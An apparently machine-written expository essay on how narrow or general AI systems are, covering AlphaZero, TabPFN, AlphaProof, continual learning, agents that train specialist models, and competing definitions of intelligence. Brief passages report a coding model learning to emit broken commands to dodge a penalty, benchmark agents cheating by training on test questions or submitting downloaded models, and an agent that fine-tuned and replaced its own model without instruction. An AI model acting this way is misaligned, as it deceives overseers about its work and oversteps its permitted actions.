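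*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares a specialist language model, trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, with a shared model trained the same way on mathematics and other fields. Each model made 64 attempts at each of the 30 problems in a 2025 mathematics competition. The shared model did better on 16 problems and worse on 11, and the two tied on three. If the extra fields had no effect and each of the 27 untied problems were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 44% of the time. The count is weak evidence that sharing helped, although the paper reports that the gains outweighed the losses overall, and the results show no sign of serious harm. But mathematics and other kinds of reasoning have a lot in common, and both models could already use language before this training, so the result may not apply to a network that starts from random weights and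 has to learn chess and Go together.

### Finding the source of narrowness

In one Rogue-Gym dungeon that was in neither agent's training set, an agent trained on 10 dungeons scored 0.6 and an agent trained on 40 scored 503.9. The first agent mostly walked left, away from both the gold and the stairs. The 30 extra dungeons may not account for the whole difference, because the second agent's training also included a penalty on large weights, and Kanagawa and Kaneko give no score in that dungeon for an agent with only one of the two changes.

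To call a model "narrow because of the data" is to make a claim about what other data would have done. It means that the same learning algorithm A, given some other material D′, would produce a model A(D′) with a wider scope than A(D). One can test this by changing one factor at a time and seeing which change broadens the model. The main factors are the examples or environments, the objective, the input and output format, the size of the network and the amount of computation. The examples or environments and the objective belong to D, and the others belong to A. Korkmaz sorts methods for improving generalisation in a similar way, separating those that change the training algorithm from those that change the rewards, the observations or the way the environment behaves.

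Several of the experiments above come close to such a test:

| Factor | Comparison | Result on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | CoinRun, deeper network: 100 or 16,000 levels | 66.6% or 97.8% |
| Network | CoinRun, 100 levels: small or deeper | 66.8% or 66.6% |
| Network | CoinRun, 2,000 levels: small or deeper | 75.6% or 90.9% |
| Computation | Heist, 200 levels: 8 or 25 million steps | no improvement |
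| Objective | Chess transformer: predict the best move or the value of every move | 65.7% or 83.3% of puzzles |

The last two comparisons each changed more than one factor. The longer Heist runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16. In the chess experiment, predicting the value of every move provides about 30 examples per position instead of one, and most of the advantage seems to come from these extra examples.

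Changing one factor at a time can also mislead when the effect of one factor depends on another. Anyone who tried CoinRun only with 100 levels would conclude that the network's design did not matter. In Procgen, the small network almost completely failed to learn from varied levels, so varied material would look useless to anyone who tried only that network. A model that stays narrow after a change of training material may therefore still become broader if its developers also enlarge the network.

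In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2023) used reinforcement learning to train networks on planning problems, such as rearranging stacks of blocks. They wanted each network to solve problems of any size in its domain. Some failures occurred because the network's design could not represent certain relations between objects, and others because the objective rewarded the shortest solution. A general method can easily solve the blocks problem, but no efficient general method can always find the shortest solution. They largely solved both problems by adding some ready-made facts to the input and changing the objective, while keeping the same reinforcement learning method.

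AlphaZero's networks are narrow because of both their training data and their encoding, and a single network for chess and Go would require changing both. Adding Go games to the chess network's training material would fail because its inputs and outputs do not fit Go. A format that fits both games would not be enough without training on both, since Soemers and colleagues' networks could process many games but played badly in most of those they had not trained on. A larger network or longer training on chess would only produce a stronger chess player.

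Games that share a board need a smaller change to the encoding. The same position can have opposite values in Hex and Misère Hex, so a network trained on both can do no better than an average, like w = 4 in the example above, unless its input identifies the game. One extra input would be enough to do that.

Procgen's format already fits all its games. Every game uses images of 64 by 64 pixels and the same 15 actions, but the standard procedure, which *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) follows, is to train a separate agent for each game on 200 or 500 levels. Researchers could train one agent on all 16 games without changing its inputs or outputs. (With a much wider range of tasks, training can also produce agents that adapt to a new task within an episode.)

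To train a text transformer on a different task, only the text needs to change. Chess games, recipes and computer programs can all use the same vocabulary, and the text usually makes clear what kind of task it is. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that turns positions from a game-playing program into written questions and answers for training a language model. Li and colleagues' Othello transformer is less flexible because its 60 tokens for squares cannot represent English sentences. With an ordinary text vocabulary, the same design could train on Othello moves or on a library of books. It would probably need more parameters and computation to learn much from the books, but adding these would not teach it English if it trained only on Othello moves.

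Training material that looks narrow can still teach somewhat wider skills. Mészáros and colleagues trained a network only on ordinary chess, and it won 76 of its 250 games as Black in Horde, a chess variant in which Black does not win by checkmate. The topic of the training material is therefore an imperfect guide to what a model can do, which matters to developers who remove dangerous material from training data.

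## Trained models that go on learning

AlphaZero's chess network stops learning when its training ends. Its parameters are then fixed, so even after losing a hundred games to the same trap, it would evaluate the opening position exactly as before. This makes its learning algorithm easy to distinguish from its trained model. The distinction is harder to draw for many newer systems. Some learn from examples in their input while their parameters stay fixed, some keep changing their parameters while in use, and some write and run the code that trains another model.

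### Learning from examples in the input

No single line could fit both the house prices and the blood pressures in the first section, since the input 50 needed two different outputs. A network that learns in context avoids this conflict because its input contains solved examples as well as the query:

- (50, 150,000), (100, 250,000), query 150 → 350,000
- (30, 115), (50, 125), query 70 → 135

One network with fixed parameters can give both answers if it works out the line from the examples each time. Training on many different tasks can produce such a network, as a toy version shows. Suppose that every training task follows a rule y = a · x, where a is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The network receives one solved pair (x₁, y₁) and a query x, and it has a single parameter, w:

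prediction = w · (y₁ / x₁) · x + (1 − w) · 2x

The first part works out the slope from the example, while the second ignores the example and uses the average slope, 2. For a query of 10, the right answer is 10, 20 or 30, depending on the slope. With w = 0 the network always answers 20, so its average squared error is (100 + 0 + 100) / 3, or about 67. For other values of w the error is about 67 × (1 − w)², so training moves w to 1, where the network relies entirely on the example. With w frozen there, the network can handle a slope that never occurred in training, such as 7. Given the pair (3, 21) and the query 10, it answers 70.

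The division is already built into the formula. A real network has to learn weights that perform such a calculation, and it usually does worse on tasks unlike those in training. But training favours learning the calculation in the same way, because the rule changes from task to task. Memorising any one rule hardly reduces the error, whereas using the examples does reduce it.

Ordinary training runs a learning algorithm A on data D to produce parameters θ = A(D). With θ frozen, the network computes f_θ(D′, x), where D′ is the set of examples in the input and x is the query. The rule it applies to x depends on D′, so the trained model acts as a learning algorithm. DiscoRL's meta-network was also trained, but the agents that used it still had to change their own parameters.

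### A network that fits new tables

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained a transformer called TabPFN to fill in missing entries in one column of a table from the other columns. They trained it on about 100 million artificial tables. To make each one, a program generated a random network of causes and effects, passed random numbers through it, and took some of the results as columns. The program then hid part of one column, and TabPFN learned to predict the hidden values. The researchers did this training only once, and it took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards.

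To use TabPFN on a real table, an analyst gives it the complete and incomplete rows together, and the network makes its predictions in a single pass. In tests on 29 real datasets where the task was to sort rows into classes, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds on average and beat every conventional method, even after their hyperparameters had been tuned for four hours. On a scale where 1 is the best result for each dataset and 0 the worst, TabPFN scored 0.939. CatBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, scored 0.752 with its default settings and 0.822 after tuning.

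TabPFN was trained only on artificial tables, so its parameters contain no facts about medicine or credit risk. They contain an inductive bias learned from those tables. For example, engineers normally write special code to handle missing values, but Hollmann and colleagues included missing values in the training tables and let the network learn to handle them. This moved work from A to D. TabPFN's main competence is learning, which complicates the view that learning and competence are separable.

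Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on tables of up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, and they expect other methods to do better on larger ones. *A systematic evaluation of in-context learning in large language models*, a study of antibodies, left TabPFN out of one task because the task had 813,878 training examples. On a table of 10,000 rows and 10 columns, TabPFN takes 0.2 seconds to make one prediction, about a thousand times as long as CatBoost. Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN may also have less of an advantage in medicine, where *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* found that established methods do equally well.

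### An agent that improves within a few attempts

In-context learning also works for tasks that require action. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world with changing rules. One rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a new object when the two come close together. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment.

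Each trial, or attempt at a task, lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then resets, but the agent keeps its memory. In training, the agent had one to six trials at each task before its memory was cleared, so it could get more reward by exploring early and later using what it had found. An automatic procedure chose the training tasks from a pool of 25 billion, selecting those that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at the time.

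DeepMind then froze the parameters and tested the agent on 1,000 new tasks. Its score improved with more trials on over 80% of them. The largest gain came between one trial and two, but the agent continued to improve with up to 13, more than it had ever had in training. On another 30 tasks, which the researchers designed by hand, it improved about as quickly as human players did. (The players reported a lag in the controls, which may have lowered their scores.)

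Agents trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks adapted better to new tasks than agents trained on 200 million, and the difference was greater for larger networks. The agent failed at some tasks that people solved, including one where the player has to use one object as a tool to move another, a situation that rarely arises in the training world.

A model's scope includes the skills it picks up in context. Freezing the parameters still fixes that scope, because θ determines the response to every possible input, including inputs that teach the model a new skill. A tester can find out what a chess network does by trying positions. With TabPFN or the Adaptive Agent, the tester would also have to try whatever someone might teach it, and a poor score before any examples is weak evidence about the score after them.

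AlphaZero's chess network cannot learn in this way. Its input describes only the current game, so it cannot use the results of earlier ones. It also trained under a single set of rules, so being able to work out new rules would not have reduced its loss.

### AlphaProof's training on the problem at hand

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's program for proving theorems, can restart an AlphaZero-style training loop for a single hard problem. It works in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A network with three billion parameters suggests steps and estimates how many remain, and a tree search uses these estimates to look for a complete proof. The network first became a general prover by training on about 80 million problems (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*).

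If a long search with this network fails, AlphaProof can use *test-time reinforcement learning*. A language model writes variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. For a statement about all whole numbers, one variant might cover only the even ones. The most promising variants are used to generate more, for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of the general network then trains on the original problem and its variants.

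The variants are necessary because the network learns only from successful proofs and disproofs. If it practised only on a problem it could neither prove nor disprove, it would learn nothing. It can solve some easier variants, and what it learns from them can help it solve the original problem.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved in each of three sets. Computing time is the average per problem, measured on one of Google's TPU chips.

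| Method | Time on one chip | School competitions | International Olympiad | Putnam (university) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with frozen parameters | 2 minutes | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search with frozen parameters | 12 hours | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Test-time training | 50 days | 97.5 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Test-time training | 500 days | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

These figures do not show how much of the improvement comes from training and how much from extra computation. Extending search 360-fold, from two minutes to 12 hours, added 10.5 points on the Olympiad problems and 11.5 on the Putnam problems. The longest training runs used a thousand times as much computation as the 12-hour search and added a further 14.6 and 16.7 points. If search had kept gaining at the same rate for each tenfold increase in computation, it would have added about 12 and 13.5 points. Its gains might well have levelled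 off sooner, though, whereas Hubert and colleagues found that test-time training kept solving new problems as the runs got longer.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days of test-time training. A separate program solved a geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems.

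The whole AlphaProof system can therefore do more than the scope of its general network suggests. If its parameters were frozen, AlphaProof could only search, and its best result on the Olympiad problems would drop from 58.3% to 43.7%. The specialised copy may get worse at unrelated theorems, but the general network remains available for the next problem. When AlphaZero has more time for a difficult chess position, it can only search further with the same network, because it doesn't practise similar positions before choosing a move.

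### Continual learning in products

*Continual learning* means that a model keeps learning from new material over a long period, ideally without losing earlier skills. In 2026, the leading language models still do not update their weights this way. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, explains that developers freeze a model's weights when they release it, so a user's praise in a chat does not change them. The article argues that this is sensible for now, because if every piece of feedback changed the weights, malicious users could teach the model to be racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training.

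Learning outside the parameters is more common. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes systems that save useful memories and revise their own instructions, often with a person approving each change. These changes require few resources and are easy to inspect or undo. Wang (2026) notes in *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?* that an agent can learn this way to choose the right tool or to check that a task is finished, without a new model. This is in-context learning with a longer memory. The Adaptive Agent lost everything it had learned when a new task began, but an agent with saved notes can be more capable after a month of work than on its first day, without any change to θ.

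Notes may not be enough for every task. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2026) compares notes with updates to a model's parameters, and argues for updates when a task's results can be checked reliably. Gradient Flow expects regular updates to spread more slowly, because companies first need ways to protect private data, detect deliberately harmful examples and return to an earlier version if something goes wrong.

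Some companies already update their models frequently. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, retrains its coding model, Composer, on interactions with real users and produces a new version every five hours. According to a summary on daily.dev, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often as a result, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The model also learned to sometimes produce broken commands, which avoided a penalty, or ask unnecessary questions instead of making an edit. Continual learning is also sold for much narrower models. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports that MVTec, which sells image-recognition software to factories, has added a feature for adapting models to changes in production.

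Each version of Composer is still a trained model with its own scope, which may be wider or narrower than the previous version's. A frozen copy keeps the same abilities, but by the next day users have a different model under the same name, so test results can go out of date. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests depends on the same weights as its other abilities, so later learning could erase it. AlphaZero's chess network has neither problem, because the saved network doesn't change and a test of its strength remains valid.

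### Models that train other models

A language model that can write and run code has another way around its own limits. If it plays a game badly, it can train a separate network to play instead. Much of the necessary software is free. Plaat lists several open versions of AlphaZero's method, including AlphaZero General, which runs on modest hardware and comes with small games such as Connect Four and Othello on a six-by-six board. To play Connect Four this way, a language model would only need to start the program, wait, and pass on the trained network's moves, without itself getting any better at the game.

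*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents can train other language models. Each agent receives a small model that has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant. The agent has ten hours on one graphics processor to make the model as good as possible at a single test, such as one in school mathematics or programming. It has to find or create the training data, choose a method and write the code. With four small models and seven tests, a full evaluation produces 28 specialist models.

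In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train the model Gemma-3-4B to write short programs. Its first attempt, on about 203,000 examples, ran out of time after nearly six hours. Claude then used only 20,000 examples, and the trained model solved 28.7% of the problems, compared with none before training. Another round raised this to 37.3%. The whole run took nine hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in Claude usage fees.

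The best agent in the March 2026 paper averaged 23.2%, while the versions of the small models that their own developers had trained as assistants averaged 51.1%. The untrained models averaged 7.5% with no examples but 18.1% with a few solved examples in the input, so in-context learning alone could account for most of the agent's improvement over 7.5%.

Agents did much better at *function calling*, which means turning a request into a correct command for another program. One agent brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of this skill, while Google's version scored 67%. Google's developers wanted a model that was good at many things, whereas the agent only had to raise the score on one test.

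Agents have improved since then. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports results on the same benchmark for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, working through the coding tool Codex. The small model in this case was Qwen3-4B, which averaged 4.5 before further training.

| Test | Trained by the agent | Official version |
|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 93.5 | 84.0 |
| School mathematics | 75.0 | 82.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 15.0 | 26.7 |
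| Graduate-level science | 30.5 | 33.3 |
| Programming | 56.1 | 70.1 |
| Health advice | 27.5 | 29.6 |
| Creative writing | 13.6 | 49.2 |
| Weighted average | 36.5 | 44.8 |

The agent's scores come from a different specialist model for each test, but a single official model produced all the scores in the last column. AlphaZero also used a separately trained model for each of chess, shogi and Go, though engineers prepared those runs and here a language model does.

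Agents can also train models for tasks that involve no text. NVIDIA, which sells the processors for such work, reports that Codex built a practice environment for counting objects in pictures and used it to raise a small model's accuracy from 25.0% to 96.9%. In the case study *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026), an agent ran most of the more than 70 experiments to train a walking controller for a four-legged robot, although a person set the general direction.

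Some agents change the learning algorithm as well as the training material. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model designed a new network for each of 17 varied tasks, and the method beat published results on 11 of them. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that, during training, examines a network and can alter its data, objective, update rule or design.

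A specialist can be an ordinary program instead of a neural network. In *AutoHarness* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly small language model, wrote programs that play 16 single-player text games and revised each one up to 256 times. The finished programs play without a language model. Their average score was 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning and 0.707 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model from the same family as Flash. GPT-5.2 still did better than the programs on five of the games and worse on only three. Two-player games were harder because a good program often has to search through the opponent's possible replies.

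Money and computing time limit how far an agent can extend its abilities by training specialists. In *LLMZero* (2026), an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 checked its training runs every 5 to 30 minutes and decided whether to continue, adjust or restart them. Each task cost $635 to $1,146 in language-model fees and took 488 to 709 hours of processor time. AlphaZero's practice games for chess took about 45,000 chip-hours, far more than the ten hours that PostTrainBench allows. Rank and colleagues also caught some agents cheating by training on the test questions, or by downloading a finished model and submitting it as their own work.

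Training specialist models is also much easier than doing AI research in general. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from early evidence that AI cannot yet automate the whole research process. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) finds that systems can keep useful changes and sometimes get better at making them, but that nobody has shown improvement that reliably speeds itself up.

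When an agent trains a specialist, the scope of the agent's own model does not change. Training a Connect Four player is within that scope, even if playing Connect Four well is not. The scope of the whole system does grow, and is at least

scope(θ) ∪ scope(θ₁) ∪ scope(θ₂) ∪ …

where θ is the agent's model and θ₁, θ₂ and so on are the specialists it has trained so far. This works like the menu of game networks in the first section, except that the system can add items to the menu itself.

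Freezing θ therefore does not determine what such a system can do. Its limits depend more on its access to processors, data and training software, and on whether it is allowed to run the models it produces. AlphaZero's chess network can output only chess moves, so it cannot start a training run. A coding agent with enough access may even change its own parameters. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes controlled experiments in which an agent on a routine maintenance job fine-tuned and replaced the model it was running on, without being instructed to.

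## Whether generality belongs to the learner or to what it has learned

AlphaZero's chess network, combined with search, beats any human player but cannot learn another game. DeepMind used the program that trained it, which cannot itself play chess, to produce strong networks for three games. Researchers disagree about which of these achievements counts as intelligence, because some define intelligence as the ability to acquire skills and others define it as the skills a finished system has.

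### Children and experts

People already use "intelligent" in both ways when they describe each other. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford, points out that people call a child intelligent for learning quickly, even if the child knows little, and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems, whether or not the expert is still learning. He thinks the usual definitions of *superintelligence* confuse the two. In 1966, for example, I. J. Good described an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. This defines the machine by its competence and leaves open whether it can still learn.

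Learning and competence usually go together in people, but they can come apart. Drexler imagines an expert who can no longer form long-term memories because of a drug or a neurological defect. The expert might still find brilliant solutions, and nobody would deny that this takes intelligence. In AI the separation is routine. Rewards shape a model's parameters during reinforcement learning, but the trained model acts without receiving any. Drexler lists several related differences:

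| | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Performing and learning | go together | developers can separate them |
| Experience | one person's, in sequence | pooled from many copies running at once |
| Passing on knowledge | teaching and study | downloading a file |

Drexler equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, which is learning in a broad sense. He argues that no single system needs to have this ability. A group of specialised programs that design, train and test other programs could have it collectively, without any of them modifying itself. AlphaZero's training program is a small example, since DeepMind used it to make a Go network without changing the chess network. It is far from open-ended, though, because people had to supply the rules and encoding for each game.

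### Skill that data can buy

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, treats intelligence as entirely a matter of how a system learns. *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines it as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill across a range of tasks, adjusted for their difficulty. If two systems start with the same knowledge and practise equally on tasks they did not know in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

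Chollet warns against confusing a process with its product. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used a more general ability to learn it. The same inference fails for a chess program, because its programmers may have done all the thinking. He uses this distinction to answer the complaint that critics redefine intelligence whenever a machine masters something new. He thinks the critics have a point, because the intelligence was in the engineers' work and the finished program is no more intelligent than the paper a proof is written on.

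Training a program on data, instead of writing its rules by hand, does not remove the problem. Chollet's example is a lookup table that stores situations with the right responses. For a new situation, it copies the response to the most similar one stored. Suppose a situation is a number between 0 and 1, and each stored response also works for numbers up to 0.001 away. Then 500 evenly spaced examples cover every situation. If a situation consists of two such numbers, the table needs 250,000 examples, and for three it needs 125 million. More data increases the table's skill, but the distance over which it generalises is still 0.001. A developer with unlimited training data, as in a video game, can therefore increase skill without improving generalisation. The method becomes infeasible for complicated tasks, since ten numbers would require about 10²⁷ examples.

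The paper's terms apply directly to AlphaZero. A training algorithm for games is an "intelligent system", and the finished network for one game is a "skill program". AlphaZero's method therefore has some intelligence on this definition, while the chess network is only its output. But the method is not very efficient. It used 44 million practice games of chess, and a person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play 182,500, less than half of one per cent as many. (The person also starts with much more general knowledge, for which Chollet's definition would make an allowance.)

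Drexler's forgetful expert is hard to fit into any definition based only on acquiring skills, because the expert cannot acquire a lasting skill but can still work out an unfamiliar problem. One could reply that working it out includes a brief kind of learning, which the expert then forgets. Frozen language models are similar when they learn in context, because they lose the improvement when the input is gone. Their ability to learn this way came from training, so it is hard to say which side of Drexler's distinction it belongs on.

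### New to the system or new to its developers

Chollet separates two kinds of generalisation. *System-centric generalisation* is the ability to handle situations that are new to the system. *Developer-aware generalisation* is the ability to handle situations that are new to both the system and its developers. A hand-written program might correctly handle many cases it has never encountered, but it has no developer-aware generalisation if its author anticipated all of them.

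This changes the significance of the CoinRun experiments, in which agents trained on 16,000 levels of a video game completed almost 98% of new ones. The levels were new to the agents, but the developers had the program that generates them and could have made as many training levels as they liked. Chollet classes such tests as measuring *local generalisation*, which means handling new examples of a known task. *Broad generalisation* means handling a whole category of related tasks, including situations that nobody foresaw. A household robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would have it. *Extreme generalisation* means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019, he thought that only humans and possibly some other animals were capable of this.

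AlphaZero's chess network has local generalisation, since it plays well in reasonably normal chess positions that never came up in training. Its training method is harder to classify. Chollet notes that the two kinds of generalisation become the same if the developers count as part of the system. He also said that, as far as he knew, AlphaZero had not been applied outside board games. By 2023, DeepMind had applied programs based on it to matrix multiplication and sorting, after researchers had turned each problem into a game. The method and the researchers together had clearly handled new kinds of problem, but only part of that success was due to the algorithm.

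### Counting only what a system can do

Another approach is to ignore the process and look only at results. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) take this approach in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). They argue that what a machine can do is easier to measure than whether it thinks, and matters more for its effects on the world.

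"Levels of AGI" rates performance from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) to "superhuman" (better than everyone). It defines generality as the range of tasks for which a system reaches a chosen level of performance. It lists both AlphaZero and Stockfish as superhuman narrow AI, although AlphaZero learned from self-play and Stockfish relied on knowledge that people had written into it. The September 2023 version of ChatGPT counts as "emerging AGI" because it could attempt a wide range of tasks, most of them not very well. The paper's table has no entry for AlphaZero's training algorithm.

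However, this classification does take learning into account, because a general system must also have *metacognitive* abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues give the practical reason that developers cannot prepare a system for every possible use. Drexler also calls the ability to learn a capability. Chollet still differs from Morris and colleagues in how much weight he gives learning, which he treats as the whole of intelligence and they treat as one requirement among several.

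The scheme is weakest on measurement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives it high marks for treating generality as a separate dimension but only partial marks for testability, because the scheme describes what a future test should be like without supplying one. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks the test should contain and what share of them a general system must pass. The same systems would rank very differently on a long list of board games than on a long list of office tasks.

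*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) partly fills the gap. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including learning, perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and proposes comparing AI systems with a broad sample of adults who have finished secondary school on each one. A system that lags behind people in any faculty does not match their generality, however good it is at the rest. The paper recommends private test questions and several kinds of task for each faculty, which would make it harder for developers to raise scores through the training data or built-in knowledge that Chollet warns about. But suitable tests of learning, attention and social cognition are still scarce.

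### How quickly a system adapts

Definitions of AGI differ over whether an AI must be able to do tasks immediately or learn to do them. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) choose learning in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, but reject the word "general". Their goal for AI research is *superhuman adaptable intelligence* (SAI), a system that can learn to outperform people at anything people do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They measure progress by how quickly a system learns a new task.

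Goldfeder and colleagues say that their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they object to his use of human intelligence as the standard for AI. They argue that people are specialised animals who do not notice their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but he is weak compared with a good computer program.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He considers the brain general because it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, so people can master only a tiny part of what is possible. The two sides are partly making different claims, since Hassabis describes what a learner could learn with unlimited resources, while Goldfeder and colleagues describe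 what the same learner can achieve in a lifetime.

The paper's case for specialisation is less convincing. It cites the no-free-lunch theorem, which gives equal weight to every conceivable task, so it is weak evidence about the tasks people have. It also argues that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each approaches zero. That is true, but a useful general system would need to cover only finitely many tasks, and learning one can help with others. Interference between tasks is a better argument, although its importance has to be measured case by case.

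Speed is also an ambiguous measure. AlphaZero mastered chess in nine hours of training, much faster than any person could. But it learned extremely slowly per game, needing millions of practice games, and it used 5,000 chips to play them. Chollet's definition penalises the number of games, whereas a ranking by hours would favour whoever owned the most chips. Goldfeder and colleagues mention realistic limits on resources but do not explain how to weigh hours against chips or games. The table applies each view to AlphaZero.

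| | AlphaZero's training method | Its chess network |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler | can develop new capabilities, within a limited range | competence without learning |
| *On the Measure of Intelligence* | an intelligent system, though an inefficient one | a skill program |
| Morris and colleagues | no rating | superhuman narrow AI |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | adapts quickly by the clock, to a limited range of tasks | does not adapt |

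### Three networks and a menu

If a programmer puts AlphaZero's chess, shogi and Go networks behind one menu, as in the first section, the resulting program plays three games, but has anything become more general?

The program has become more general by Morris and colleagues' measure, since it now performs at a superhuman level on three tasks instead of one. It is still narrow, because they define a narrow system as one with a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks", and three board games are such a set.

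Burnell and colleagues would also give the program credit for all three games, since they recommend testing a whole system together with its built-in modules. They recommend this because outsiders often cannot separate a product's parts, and the results for one part may not show how the whole product behaves. They admit that, oddly, better tools would then make the same model count as more intelligent, as if a calculator made its owner more intelligent. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can look up historical events on the internet, a history quiz tests its ability to search rather than its memory.

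On Chollet's definition, the menu adds no intelligence, because the programmer knew the three games in advance and had a network ready for each. Chollet makes the same objection to AI tests that combine many known tasks. Developers can prepare for all of them, so a longer list still measures only skill. The answer is the same for SAI, since the program cannot learn a fourth game at all, let alone learn it faster.

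The program is broader than the chess network in what it can do today, and someone who wants to play its three games should prefer it. But the number of games it plays is not evidence of whether it could learn another. The scope of a finished system is separate from its ability to extend that scope, and a single rating for "generality" hides the difference.

If a single network matched the menu's scores on all three games, any advantage would have to appear elsewhere, for instance in how much training each needed to learn a fourth game. Soemers and colleagues found that training on Hex helped a network learn a variant with the opposite goal, so skills from one game can be useful in another. A shared network might combine useful features from all three games, which the menu's separate networks cannot do, but only an experiment could show whether it does.

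Tasks that combine freely are a harder test for a menu of specialists. Ten optional rule changes to chess, each switched on or off independently, would produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions of the game. At nine hours each on DeepMind's hardware, training a separate network for every version would take 384 days. With twenty changes, there would be more than a million versions, and the training would take over a thousand years. A network that received the rules as part of its input might learn the effect of each change from a small sample of versions and then play the others without further training. If it played them well, that would be good evidence of generalisation, which a menu of specialists could not provide.

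The distinction between a menu and a single model is not always clear. Some large models contain a router that sends each input to a few specialised groups of parameters. Goldfeder and colleagues take this as a sign that breadth depends on specialisation inside the model. But these models differ from a fixed menu because training produces the router and the specialised parts together, and the router can handle inputs that no programmer sorted in advance.

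Much therefore depends on the part of the system that chooses. In a 2017 online discussion, a commenter observed that anyone with a computer can run a different program for each task, and that a real AGI should be able to do at least as much. The comparison works because a person can also look for or write a new program when no existing one is suitable. A coding agent that trains specialist models can sometimes do this too, but a system that only picks from a fixed set of models cannot.

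### The argument over AlphaGo Zero

The 2017 discussion of AlphaGo Zero continued an older dispute. From 2008, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had debated whether an AI that improved itself might suddenly become far more capable than everything else in the world, an event they called "foom". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later assessment of the debate, quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that "fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

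Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo Zero supported his side. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, a post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, he pointed out that DeepMind had merged two networks into one and discarded the human games and hand-designed features, and that the program had become stronger. In three days, a fairly simple algorithm surpassed centuries of human knowledge of Go without using any of it.

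As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialised components from many companies, which would stop any one laboratory from getting far ahead. DeepMind had needed neither to build AlphaGo. Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed world in which self-play is possible. But people had played Go under the same rules for centuries and learned far more slowly. If progress was already this fast without the abilities that make people general, he saw little reason to expect slow, piecemeal progress once AI had them.

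Hanson answered that computer science already had many simple tools with superhuman abilities. Programs sort lists better than people, and linear regression, the least-squares method of the first section, predicts better than people in many fields. All these tools together had not come close to producing human-level AI. Most useful software combines many of them in complicated ways, and managing that complexity is usually the hard part. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as one more good tool but did not think it showed how many more were needed. He thought the best evidence of that was the complexity of systems that already had broad abilities, such as the human brain.

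One commenter noticed that the argument depended on what people meant by the AI system. The network by itself played one game, while the apparatus around it, including self-play and search, learned to play games. Someone could conclude that people had worked for years to build a narrow Go player if they meant the network, or that people had found a tool for learning many tasks, one at a time, if they meant the apparatus. The commenter also wondered whether a future AI might take over the researchers' job of adapting the apparatus to new tasks.

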